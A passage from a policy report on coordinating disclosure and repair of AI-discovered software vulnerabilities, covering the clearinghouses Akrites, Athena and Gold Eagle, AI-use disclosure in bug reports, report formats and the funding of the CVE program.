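OpenAI's open-ended deadlines protect small projects better, though they give users of the software no certainty. FIRST could extend its guidelines for multi-party disclosure to cover both approaches, since it has members that find vulnerabilities and members that receive reports of them.

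Pacing works best when recipients publish their expectations. In guidance published in July, CISA and its partners asked software makers and online services for public policies on how to submit, test and track reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). A project could state in the same policy how many reports it can handle each month. Finders would then know the limit, and anyone could see who had exceeded it.

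### Stating that AI was used

The kernel's developers treat bugs found with AI as public, and Anthropic labels every report that started with its models. In May 2025 curl began asking reporters whether they had used AI. These projects and companies don't all have the same reason for identifying AI use.

Christian Hopps raised that problem on the IETF's general discussion list in February 2026, when participants were considering whether people should disclose their use of AI in IETF documents. He asked whether readers would use the disclosure to discard anything marked "yes" or to help them review the text. The same question applies to flaw reports. If maintainers reject reports that disclose AI use, as some GNOME projects would have to, reporters have a reason to lie, and maintainers won't be able to detect the lie in a well-edited report.

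Disclosing AI use is more useful if it changes how maintainers read a report. Jessy Ayala, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told the CVE Program's forum that AI-assisted reports sometimes cite files and functions that don't exist, so maintainers who know a report used AI could first check that those exist. Disclosure also helps them guess whether someone else will find the flaw, but only if it includes the model and roughly how much searching it took.

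AI companies will probably follow this norm without pressure, since a flaw found by their model is good advertising. Individual reporters have little to gain from following it, and no one can reject their reports for breaking it without first knowing that they used AI.

### Reports that machines can read

The IETF can handle this norm more easily because a report format is a technical specification, as security.txt was. Standard formats exist for published flaws, but most organizations accept reports as free text. John Carroll, who runs the independent disclosure service The Clearing Room, proposed a format for these initial reports in *Triageable Evidence Format (TEF)* (2026).

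A report in this format has two required parts. The first identifies the product, the affected versions and the type of weakness. The second gives the evidence as a set of conditions, an action and a result. For the compression library, the condition would be a program running a particular version, the action would be opening a specially made file, and the result would be the library overwriting memory. The reporter can attach commands, logs and files, each with a hash. Software can check reports for missing required parts and sort them by product before a person reads them. Carroll forbids recipients from running attached files without explicit permission, which is sensible because an attachment may be an exploit.

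Anyone can submit a draft like this to the IETF, so submission doesn't imply the IETF's support. Carroll's draft was due to expire in October 2026 unless he renewed it. Even formats the IETF publishes may not be adopted. Few organizations ever used IODEF, its format for describing incidents.

Longpre and colleagues have built a comparable system for reporting flaws in AI models, with help from CERT/CC, MITRE, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their consultations, reporters wanted short forms while recipients wanted enough detail to act, and any format has to balance the two. The twelve channels they compared had between 7 and 53 fields. In their own form, later questions depend on earlier answers, and one report can go to several organizations, so reporters don't have to enter the same details repeatedly.

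An AI model can fill in a structured form as easily as it writes paragraphs, so the form won't make a report true. But some fields are easy to check automatically. Ayala's team is developing a tool called MINT that checks whether the files and functions in a report exist, assesses the report's quality and severity by the project's own policies, and writes a summary for a person to confirm. If GitHub built such checks into its private reporting form, finders would have to adopt the format to submit reports there.

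### AI companies as numbering authorities

Lindsey Cerkovnik, the CISA official in charge of vulnerability coordination, said in April 2026 that AI companies should be better represented in the CVE program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By then, Gibson's prediction that Anthropic and OpenAI would both become numbering authorities had come true for OpenAI, which in November 2025 published its policy for assigning identifiers to flaws that outsiders report in its own products (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic became a numbering authority on July 28, 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026).

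OpenAI's narrow role excludes jailbreaks and other unwanted model behavior, as well as the flaws that its models find in other people's software, which cause most of the extra work. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial of a role that covers those flaws. Participating companies would have to confirm each finding through human review and reproducible evidence, check for duplicates, propose a fix when feasible and help pace disclosures. The program could thus make four of the other norms in the table conditions of a privilege it controls.

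The trial also bars an AI company from assigning an identifier for a product whose maker is itself a numbering authority. If a project's policy names another authority, the company must work with that authority where it can. It must also tell suppliers that they can choose their own authority. If a supplier isn't a numbering authority and nobody else has published a record after 72 hours, the company may publish one.

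Seventy-two hours is little time for the three volunteers to prepare a fix, and once a record is published, anyone can learn that the library has a flaw, even if the fix isn't ready. The pilot's other terms require companies to notify maintainers first and avoid needless exposure, so the 72-hour rule probably applies only once a flaw is ready for disclosure. A maintainer who reads the rule without that context could easily take it as a three-day deadline.

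The July forum produced no clear agreement on wider changes to the program, and in August the CVE Board stressed that the pilot stays within the existing rules. The pilot still has better prospects than the other norms. Companies want the role because it lets them number and publish their findings without waiting weeks for someone else to do it. Anyone can read the resulting records and judge their quality, and the CVE Program can end the arrangement after the trial.

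The program's power is limited, though, because companies can report flaws without being numbering authorities. If its terms are too strict, they can get identifiers from GitHub, MITRE or the affected vendor like every other finder, much as the banks went to ETSI after the TLS working group turned them down. The program also has no such leverage over the thousands of individual finders who have never wanted the role. Only the maintainers and platforms that receive their reports can refuse them.

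## One clearinghouse or many

Maintainers can reject careless reports, but they can't see whether a good one is also waiting in four other organizations' queues. A clearinghouse that receives reports from many finders could see this. Between May and July 2026, companies, the Linux Foundation and the US government started six initiatives to deal with AI-found flaws. Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle are clearinghouses, while Lightwell, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) and the Open Secure AI Alliance mainly supply fixes or tools. The founders of Akrites, Athena and OSERA all warned against fragmented efforts, but they started three separate initiatives.

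### Akrites

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites on June 25 with about twenty founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, and the telecom companies Ericsson and Vodafone. The foundation said organizations had been working separately on the same flaws, which overwhelmed maintainers with duplicates and sometimes led to conflicting patches.

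Akrites works in four steps. If a bank finds the flaw in the compression library, it first sends Akrites a report. A shared security incident response team then compares the report with others and checks that the flaw is real. The team prepares a repair, and everyone involved discloses the flaw on the same day.

According to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026), each Akrites member lends the project between one and ten engineers, so twenty members would supply between 20 and 200 people. By August Akrites had already received thousands of reports, and its chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, estimated that 30% were duplicates. At that rate, 3,000 reports would contain 2,100 distinct flaws. If each took four hours to check and ten to fix, the work would take 29,400 hours, or about ten months for 20 full-time engineers and one month for 200. New reports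 would keep arriving during that time.

Some people who already had a way of handling flaws were wary. In August, Albert Veli asked whether Akrites duplicated the distributors' private list. He feared that parallel processes would split the community.

Perron, the response team's director, confirmed that the list covers only the last of the four steps and said that Akrites did not want to reinvent anything. By default, its engineers would remove duplicates, confirm each flaw and have a patch ready before any disclosure. They would use the reporting procedures that bigger projects already have, and they were exploring how to work with the distributors.

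That settles the question about the distributors' list, but Akrites' first three steps still overlap with what Athena and Gold Eagle do. There is also some tension in the plan, since Perron wants to involve maintainers early in writing a fix, but a maintainer who isn't told until the patch is ready loses days in which they could have started work or warned that the patch would break something.

A sharper dispute concerned unmaintained projects. Eli Schwartz of the Linux distribution Gentoo had heard that Akrites would declare itself the "maintainer of last resort" if a project didn't fix its software fast enough. Another, more bitter message in the discussion predicted that the Linux Foundation would copy a volunteer's project and "fix it without you". David Wheeler, who works at the foundation but not on Akrites, pointed to the announcement, which limits the role to critical packages with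 no active maintainer.

Wheeler's correction is right about the text, but someone still has to decide when a maintainer is inactive. A volunteer who has been silent for a month may be ill or on vacation. Even so, a known institution that can step in would be useful, because the alternative may be a stranger like the one who took over XZ Utils.

Akrites depends heavily on the older bodies. OpenSSF helped launch it, and Robinson is also OpenSSF's chief technology officer. Akrites's main platform is based on CERT/CC's VINCE, with language models added to match duplicates and draft patches. In August, engineers from member companies were about to test the platform's security, and Robinson expected it to start taking automated reports in September.

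### Athena and the old versions

Athena, the coalition run by Chainguard, starts with the software its members have installed. According to Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks*, members submit findings through an encrypted portal. Chainguard merges duplicates, traces when each mistake entered the code, and checks whether the newest version still contains it. It then repairs a whole library in batches and gives members private, patched builds 30 days before disclosure.

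Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* describes how the company decides which flaws to share with the security and network companies that block attacks. Each recipient lists the software it covers, the kinds of attack it can block and the notice it needs. A person at Chainguard reviews the list, and a filter then sends that recipient only the flaws that match.

This reaches fewer people than a general mailing would. But the private builds add a risk, because anyone who obtains one can compare it with the public version and look for what changed.

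If the newest version of a library has the flaw, Athena passes the fix to Akrites, which takes it to the maintainers. Chainguard handles flaws that exist only in older versions. AI models find many of these because they scan the versions that companies actually run. The maintainers fixed some of these flaws years ago without requesting a CVE identifier, so operators' scanners don't flag them. Maintainers also usually refuse patches for old versions and tell users to upgrade instead.

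*The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), Chainguard's status report on Athena in The Hacker News, says the first disclosures would cover about 50 such flaws, starting on September 28. When a project has no way to accept a repair, Chainguard would publish a patch file and a machine-readable advisory. A week before that date, Chainguard (2026) announced that it had become a CVE Numbering Authority, which should help it with flaws that never received a CVE number.

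The other three initiatives also work mostly downstream. IBM and Red Hat started Lightwell in May for Red Hat's business customers. The Fintech Open Source Foundation set up OSERA in June for banks and other financial firms. According to the Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA*, vendors under contract to OSERA would maintain patches for old versions for 12 or 24 months. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* introduced the third in July, an effort to develop and share open security tools, building on the work of Akrites and OpenSSF.

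These efforts seem most likely to diverge on old versions. The three volunteers decide which patch is correct for the newest version of the compression library, but nobody does this for a release from 2019. Chainguard, Lightwell and an OSERA vendor could each repair that release differently, and a bank that buys from two of them would have to work out whether both copies are safe. OSERA's founders want open standards that let users verify a fix whoever wrote it, which would address this problem if the other groups adopted them.

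### Gold Eagle

Under Executive Order 14409, the government's clearinghouse was meant to coordinate software scanning and help distribute patches as well as sort reports. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists its members as the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the NSA and CISA. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14 and said it was already receiving reports of flaws, but did not say how many.

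The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, but reports come in through VINCE. Paul Ruggiero of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which operates CERT/CC, told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyze and rank the reports before CERT/CC received them for possible disclosure. Engineers from government and industry would then sort and fix the flaws, a senior official told reporters, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The new clearinghouse therefore relies on CERT/CC, the oldest of the technical bodies, for work that requires contacts with vendors.

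#### Who will use it

Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Cybersecurity Dive that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent," because researchers around the world will keep scanning what they like and writing to maintainers directly. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

Dan Lorenc of Chainguard saw Gold Eagle as the place to go when a flaw needs national coordination, and didn't expect anyone to report flaws there first. CISA's guidance fits that narrower role. As the law firm Wiley notes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the agency tells people to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure, and Gold Eagle does not replace existing programs.

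On this view, a small intake would not be a failure, because a hundred flaws in the controllers that water plants use could matter more than thousands in obscure packages. But the order's aim of coordinating scans would be harder to meet with a small intake, since a clearinghouse can't prevent duplicate work by people who don't tell it what they are scanning.

Companies may also have legal reasons to stay away. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that disclosing flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. For example, a bank might report a flaw in software it runs and later have to explain why it took three months to install the fix. National banks may be more reluctant because the office that supervises them is part of the Treasury.

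The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some liability, antitrust and regulatory action when they share threat information. It was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it. The senior official who spoke to reporters in July said that without renewal Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". Wiley advised companies to check whether the act covers their participation and suggested that contracts could fill some gaps.

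The government's recent conduct may have mattered too. In June it forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later. That power gives AI companies reason to cooperate with the government, but also to be careful about what they tell it.

#### Analysts and experience

The automated sorting Ruggiero describes partly addresses Moussouris's doubt that CERT/CC has enough analysts. Software can match duplicates and rank the remaining reports, and Lorenc thinks organizations using Mythos and similar models have already become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. But people still have to contact vendors, negotiate disclosure dates and deal with maintainers who object. If automation cut 1,000 reports to 300 good ones, CERT/CC would still have 300 cases to coordinate, and it was already turning away valid cases before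 the surge.

The Treasury's lack of experience is easier to excuse. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, so the department that works with them saw the problem early. CISA says it helps run the clearinghouse, and researchers can deal with CERT/CC rather than Treasury officials. That would work if the agencies stayed coordinated. However, Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported that in late November the White House said it was reorganizing its structure for cyber operations and policy after a leadership shake-up.

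### One flaw, five finders

Akrites says on its website that a popular library can now receive "the same vulnerability described five different ways from five reporters in one week". Suppose this happens to the compression library. As before, checking a new report takes four hours, recognizing a duplicate takes half an hour, and fixing the flaw takes ten hours.

With no clearinghouse, all five reports go to the three volunteers. Checking the first, recognizing the other four and writing a fix takes them 16 hours in total. If the descriptions differ so much that they have to check every report in full, the total rises to 30 hours. They also learn that five people found the flaw within a week, which is a reason to avoid a long embargo.

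Now suppose four of the finders go to four clearinghouses that don't share data, and the fifth writes directly to the volunteers. Each clearinghouse receives one report, has no duplicates to remove, and spends 14 hours confirming the flaw and preparing a patch. Meanwhile, the volunteers check the direct report and write their own fix, then receive four more reports with four more patches. The volunteers still spend 16 hours, and the clearinghouses spend a total of 56.

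Having several clearinghouses also hides how many groups have found the flaw. During the first week, each clearinghouse knows of only one finder, and so do the volunteers. All of them may conclude that the flaw is hard to find and agree to a long embargo, even though five separate groups already know about it.

If the four clearinghouses share data, one of them does the work and the others match their reports to it, which takes 15.5 hours in all. The volunteers take half an hour to recognize the direct report as a known flaw and perhaps three hours to review the finished patch.

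| | No clearinghouse | Four that don't share data | Four that share data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' hours | 16 | 16 | 3.5 |
| Clearinghouses' hours | 0 | 56 | 15.5 |
| Patches written | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Finders the volunteers know of in the first week | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The hours are assumptions, and the volunteers would save time in the middle case if a clearinghouse's patch reached them before they started their own. Even the best arrangement takes slightly more total work than having no clearinghouse, but paid engineers do most of it. The volunteers get that benefit only if the clearinghouses share data, and they still get the warning about rediscovery only if someone sends the number of finders and the dates with the merged report.

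The real arrangements fall somewhere between the last two columns. Athena sends fixes for current versions to Akrites, and JPMorganChase, Cisco and Chainguard belong to both. Red Hat's *Strengthening open source defense layer* places the company in both the Open Secure AI Alliance and Lightwell, and Red Hat is also a founding member of Akrites. The Linux Foundation promised that Akrites would coordinate with government efforts. Akrites and Gold Eagle both use VINCE software, which should make them easier to connect, but they can still keep separate records. Shared membership can also create duplicates if a company files the same finding in two places.

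Lorenc expects that "some flowchart about who you tell in what order" will emerge for each flaw. A good rule would be that whoever receives a report checks with the others before writing a patch. They could send a short record of the project, the file, the type of mistake and the date, without sharing the full report or any exploit. Even this record is sensitive, since a capable model may need only a hint of where to look. But only a few organizations would see it, and they already hold more sensitive information.

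### One store or several

A clearinghouse that succeeds in attracting reports accumulates unrepaired flaws, and an attacker who broke in would get all of them at once. Moussouris asked why anyone would attack more than a thousand projects and companies separately when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The concern applies to Akrites and Athena as much as to Gold Eagle.

Splitting the store helps less than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 unrepaired flaws and that each store has a 5% chance of being broken into each year, independent of the others.

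| Arrangement | Chance of at least one break-in | Chance that a thief gets every flaw | Flaws stolen in an average year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store with all 10,000 | 5% | 5% | 500 |
| Five stores with 2,000 different flaws each | 23% | Almost none | 500 |
| Five stores with copies of all 10,000 | 23% | 23% | About 2,300 |

Five separate stores prevent a single catastrophic theft but make a smaller one more likely. If finders send the same flaws to several stores, as the five did with the compression library, five stores are worse than one. A single store would probably attract more determined attackers, so its risk of theft might be well above 5%, though it could also afford better protection.

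The damage a thief could do also depends on how long the clearinghouse holds each flaw. A clearinghouse that receives 1,000 flaws a month and holds each for three months has about 3,000 at any time. If it holds them for two weeks, it has about 500. Fast repair therefore reduces the potential damage, and a growing backlog increases it. Keeping working exploits in a separate system, or deleting them once the maintainers have tested a fix, would reduce the damage further.

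At Gold Eagle's launch, officials were still creating a system to distribute information about flaws without leaking it. In November, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, took systems offline after a hack. It had not disclosed what information the attackers might have reached (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). Gold Eagle's reports come in through Carnegie Mellon's platform, so the FinCEN hack is little evidence of how safe they are there. But it does show that attackers can get into the department that houses the clearinghouse, and any copies of the reports on Treasury systems would need better protection than FinCEN's systems had.

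### How to tell whether they work

Few results were public by early December 2026, and most of the figures come from Athena. Chainguard reported more than 20,000 findings at the launch in mid-June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*, and more than 40,000 three weeks later. Its website now lists 21,175 "validated zero days", which seems to mean confirmed flaws that were previously unknown, whether or not attackers are using them. In one six-hour run of Mythos, Chainguard confirmed over a dozen flaws in a single project, most of which would let an attacker without an account run code.

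The number of repairs is much smaller. Chainguard reported more than 2,000 patches in June and gave the same figure in September, after its findings had doubled. It planned to start disclosing flaws in July but began on September 28 with about 50, or one for every 800 findings. It chose low-risk flaws to see what would go wrong before disclosing thousands more.

In September Chainguard wrote that "generating fixes was never the bottleneck" and said the problem was disclosing them responsibly. That is hard to accept without more detail, given 2,000 patches for 40,000 findings, though it could still be true because one patch can cover several findings. In July Chainguard had estimated that only about 6% of one major program's findings had reached the original projects, and that even well-run disclosure might reach half of the projects at best.

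Akrites' estimate of 30% duplicates is the only public figure on deduplication, and it would be a poor measure of success by itself. If the compression library's five reports all go to one clearinghouse, it removes four duplicates and reports a rate of 80%. If they go to different clearinghouses, each reports zero, though the maintainers still receive all the duplicates. A better measure is the number of reports maintainers receive for each distinct flaw. In the example, they would receive five without a clearinghouse, five with four separate clearinghouses, and two with four that share data. Each count includes the report from the finder who wrote to them directly.

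The number of days projects take to fix a flaw can look steady while a backlog grows. Clearinghouses should therefore count from the date anyone first received a report of the flaw, and publish the share of each month's reports that projects fixed within 30 and 90 days.

The most important measure is the share of affected systems that have the fix. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, said at the launch of Akrites that the company wanted to judge success by patches deployed rather than patches published. Akrites could choose 100 fixed flaws at random each quarter and ask members and scanning companies how many vulnerable systems they saw on the day the fix was released, a week later and a month later. Members are mostly large firms with security staff, so it would also need data from hospitals, utilities and small hosting companies.

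Moussouris urged Gold Eagle to record a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". A comparison with last year won't be enough, because models and attackers are also changing. A clearinghouse could make a better comparison when it has more equally severe flaws than it can handle. It could choose at random which ones its engineers take first and let the others go to maintainers in the usual way. If users installed fixes for the chosen flaws weeks sooner, the clearinghouse would have good evidence that it had made the difference.

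## Who pays

A clearinghouse has to pay its engineers every month, as do the older bodies whose platforms and staff it borrows. ICANN's contracts require registries and registrars to pay it fees on domain names, which bring in well over $100 million a year. The other bodies can't bill most of the people who rely on their work, so they depend on dues, conference tickets, corporate donations and government contracts.

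### Where the money comes from

The table gives recent figures for each body. FIRST's figures come from its 2024 tax filing, which Siviq's *Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams* reproduces. The IETF's come from its *Statement of Activity* for the first eleven months of 2025. The other two sources are OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) and Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Alpha-Omega is a fund attached to OpenSSF that makes grants for security work in important open source projects.

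| Body | Year | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | January–November 2025 | $18.1 million in income | Internet Society, $7.3 million in cash and $1.2 million for the endowment; investments, $3.7 million; meeting fees, $2.6 million; sponsors, $1.5 million in cash and $1.0 million in kind |
| FIRST | 2024 | $5.7 million in income | Dues, $2.1 million; conferences, $2.0 million; sponsors, $1.2 million; training, $0.3 million |
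| OpenSSF | 2025 | $5.8 million spent on 14 critical projects; $0.7 million awarded to its own technical initiatives | Corporate members and donors |
| Alpha-Omega | 2024 | $4.5 million in grants | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft |
| CERT/CC | 2026 | Part of larger federal contracts | US Department of Defense and CISA |
| CVE Program | 2026 | Part of a federal contract with MITRE | CISA |

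Cash from the Internet Society covered about 60% of the IETF's budgeted spending for 2025. Most of the society's income comes from the .org registry, which it controls, so people who buy .org names indirectly help pay for internet standards. The IETF (2024) put the society's support at $47.1 million from 2024 to 2029. The IETF's other income is less steady. In 2025, its investments earned eight times the budgeted amount, while gifts to its endowment from other donors came to $114,264, less than half the target. For 2026, the IETF (2026) budgeted 12% more spending but only 3% more revenue, and expected to lose about $1.1 million on its meetings.

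This money pays for meetings, software and publishing standards, but companies pay the salaries of most of the people who write the standards. A company could therefore hurt the IETF more by withdrawing its engineers than by ending its sponsorship.

FIRST has no dominant payer. Its dues averaged less than $3,000 per member team in 2024, so it could lose dozens of members without much trouble. It has six employees and 65 volunteers, and its reserves would cover about seven months of spending. Shared standards cost little to maintain once volunteers have written them. FIRST spent only about $281,000 on its online services, which include hosting the CVSS severity scores used worldwide.

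The costs of CERT/CC and the CVE Program are harder to estimate because their funding is part of larger contracts. The Department of Defense sponsors the institute that runs CERT/CC, and CISA supports CERT/CC's work on vulnerabilities. A cut to CERT/CC's funding would also affect Gold Eagle, which receives reports through CERT/CC's platform.

### Money after a crisis

On April 7, 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. An attacker could send a server a short message labeled as much longer and request a copy. The server would return the message along with up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which could contain passwords or encryption keys.

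Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's money, wrote a few days after Heartbleed was disclosed that the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from contract work, but that had never exceeded $1 million a year, and the project had one full-time developer. It received about $9,000 in donations in the week after Heartbleed, mostly from individuals.

About a dozen large companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, responded within three weeks by each pledging at least $100,000 a year for three years to the Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and supported other neglected projects, such as the software that synchronizes computers' clocks. OpenSSF took over its role in 2020.

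OpenSSL eventually found a steadier source of money. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026), which serves the library's commercial users, roughly broke even in 2025, with all of its revenue coming from support contracts rather than donations. Few projects could copy this, because a bank will pay for support for its encryption software but is unlikely to buy a contract for a compression library that three volunteers give away.

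#### The 2022 plan

Log4Shell set off another round of giving. Google and Microsoft started Alpha-Omega with $5 million in February 2022, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*. In May, OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation presented a ten-part plan in Washington that would cost about $150 million over two years. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged $30 million toward it.

The clearest spending figures since then come from Alpha-Omega, which awarded nearly $8.6 million in grants between its founding and the end of 2024. That is less than 6% of the amount requested in the plan and less than a third of the initial pledge. Companies also paid for related work directly, so total spending was higher. But OpenSSF's fund for its own technical initiatives gave out $100,000 in 2024, which suggests the money never arrived on the planned scale.

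The plan's results varied with how much human work each part needed. The plan called for wider use of digital signatures, which let users check where software came from. Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF supports, grew from 5 or 6 million identities a month in January 2025 to 14 or 15 million in September. OpenSSF's free courses had nearly 20,000 enrollments that year. Once a service or course exists, thousands of people can use it at little extra cost.

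Audits need experts for every project, and the number done fell well short of the plan. The goal was outside reviews of up to 200 critical components each year, but OpenSSF counted just over 60 audits and similar engagements in 2025. The plan also called for a team of experts who could step in when a project faced a serious flaw. Alpha-Omega's goals for 2025 still included creating a "Corps of Engineers" to help smaller projects in a crisis. Akrites, the closest thing to that team, came four years after the plan.

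Lack of money was only part of the difficulty. Alpha-Omega had hoped to remove critical flaws from the 10,000 most important open source projects. In 2024 it scanned more than 9,000 projects for common mistakes and reported just over 70 problems. Maintainers of small projects said they didn't want more work, and Alpha-Omega concluded that "adding money isn't a quick fix". It also judged open source projects "remarkably secure" and said most problems came from outdated components. Donors in 2024 had little reason to expect the cost of fixing the flaws that Mythos would find two years later.

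Alpha-Omega had more success paying people to work on security full time, and 63% of its 2024 grants went to this. The programming language Rust had relied on three part-time volunteers who could only react to problems. Grants let its foundation hire two full-time engineers, who built tools and studied likely attacks. A similar grant let Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, double its security releases.

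#### The money of 2026

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, which should help maintainers deal with AI-generated reports. The sum is nearly three times what Alpha-Omega granted in 2024. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux kernel developer, warned in the same announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem and that maintainers needed people to help with triage.

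Anthropic added $4 million in donations when it launched Project Glasswing in April, with $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. It also offered up to $100 million in credits for its model. Credits let a project search its code or draft patches without paying for the model, but they don't pay anyone to review the results. They also cost Anthropic less than their face value and bring it users.

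Alpha-Omega's *Blog* gives one early sign of what the money can buy. At Drupal, a website system, a grant for a resident security engineer and a separate AI security effort helped the project handle 256 AI-assisted advisories in five months. Alpha-Omega wants to judge the $12.5 million by whether maintainers fix serious flaws faster, rather than by how much AI they use. That test is sensible, but it requires measuring more than the number of advisories.

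Donors still choose which projects benefit. AWS argues that a shared fund is better than each company paying only for its favorites, because companies can work with maintainers to find the most critical projects. But open-source funding overall remains very uneven. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j, took in $2.4 million. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports this comparison, which comes from a six-author piece for a computing society. The Linux Foundation supports far more than security, so its total is a poor guide to how much it could spend on flaws.

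### The price of one more triage team

The people Kroah-Hartman mentions might each cost about $180,000 a year. FIRST paid its director of IT and security $179,496 in 2024, including benefits. According to US labor statistics, the median information security analyst earned about $125,000 that year. Benefits make up roughly 30% of an employer's total cost per employee, which brings the total to about $178,000.

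Suppose a shared team employs eight people at $180,000 each, or $1.44 million in all. Adding 25% for software, travel, legal advice and administration brings the cost to $1.8 million a year. At half these salaries, the team would cost $0.9 million a year. If it had to offer salaries of $400,000 to compete with AI companies, it would cost $4 million.

If each person has 1,600 working hours a year after holidays, training and meetings, the team has 12,800 hours. At four hours a report, it could check 3,200 reports a year, or about 270 a month, for roughly $560 per report. Keeping one person on duty around the clock would leave the team little time for anything else.

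One such team would use up nearly all of FIRST's dues but only a seventh of the $12.5 million grant, so the grant could pay for a first team. If the team also wrote fixes, at ten more hours for each flaw, it could handle only about 76 flaws a month. Anthropic alone reported about 650 a month between May and November. If all of them were real and different, checking and fixing them would take more than eight teams and cost about $15 million a year. At that rate, the grant would last about ten months.

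This estimate overstates the cost where Anthropic has already confirmed a flaw or attached a good patch, but it leaves out reports from everyone else and the cost of getting operators to install the fixes.

The staff that members lend to Akrites could matter more than its seed funding. If twenty members each lent one engineer, they would contribute about $4.5 million a year at the same rate. If each lent ten, the total would be $45 million, far more than the year's cash donations. But the engineers still work for the members, who can call them back to work on their own products.

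### The CVE contract

In a letter that became public on April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the CVE Board that the government's contract for running the CVE Program would expire the next day. MITRE said old records would stay online, but the program would stop adding new ones.

That night, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months. It later said the problem had been contract administration, not a shortage of funds, and that it had fixed the problem before the contract lapsed. Press reports put the value of the contract, which also covered related work, in the tens of millions of dollars. Hundreds of numbering authorities and everyone who used their records had a day's notice that the program might stop.

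The private fallback was small. VulnCheck reserved 1,000 identifiers to hand out if the program halted. The program was then publishing about 4,000 a month, so the reserve would have lasted about a week. At the October 2026 rate, it would have lasted less than two days.

On April 16 several longtime members of the CVE Board announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit that would take over the program. They had been planning it for a year because they thought relying on one government sponsor created a single point of failure. Kent Landfield spoke for the foundation, and the CVE Board still listed him as a member in August 2026, so the program had not removed him for supporting the move.

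CISA opposes the move. In September 2025 it argued that the program should stay publicly funded, free and neutral between vendors, and that private control would make it less of a public good. The objection is serious because a foundation would probably need money from companies whose flaws the program records. A vendor that paid a large share of the budget might want a say in how the rules treat its products.

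#### Better records and a firmer footing

The extension ran out in March 2026, but the program has continued. In September CISA published a framework for what it calls the program's "Quality Era", covering governance, participation, data systems and the content of CVE records (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the agency would lead and sustain the program "into the foreseeable future".

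Experts liked the aims more than the details. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, said that a growing share of new records lack a machine-readable one, and that nothing in the framework would change this. Without one, an operator's scanner may not be able to match a flaw to the software it affects. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said CISA could already measure many of the proposed indicators of success but hadn't published the results.

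None of the framework's four areas covers who pays. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that experts called the CVE program a single point of failure after the 2025 scare. The program still has one main sponsor, and some vulnerability experts question whether CISA should keep that role after its budget cuts.

Congress has considered a stronger guarantee. An amendment proposed for the 2027 defense bill would write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability program into law, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*. By August, lawmakers were looking more closely at formalizing the program, while officials warned that rigid rules could make the program harder to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

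A law requiring CISA to run the program could make a quiet lapse much less likely. It wouldn't settle the program's funding, because Congress decides each year how much to spend, and it could make a later move to the foundation harder. The officials' worry about rigid rules is reasonable, since the program had to add a pilot for AI companies within months, but a law could guarantee that the program exists and leave the rules to the Board.

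#### Does one payer matter if it has always paid?

The best argument for the present arrangement is its record. The US government has sponsored the CVE Program since 1999, and the contract has never lapsed. The government also pays for work that no company has much reason to fund, such as numbering flaws in products whose makers have gone out of business.

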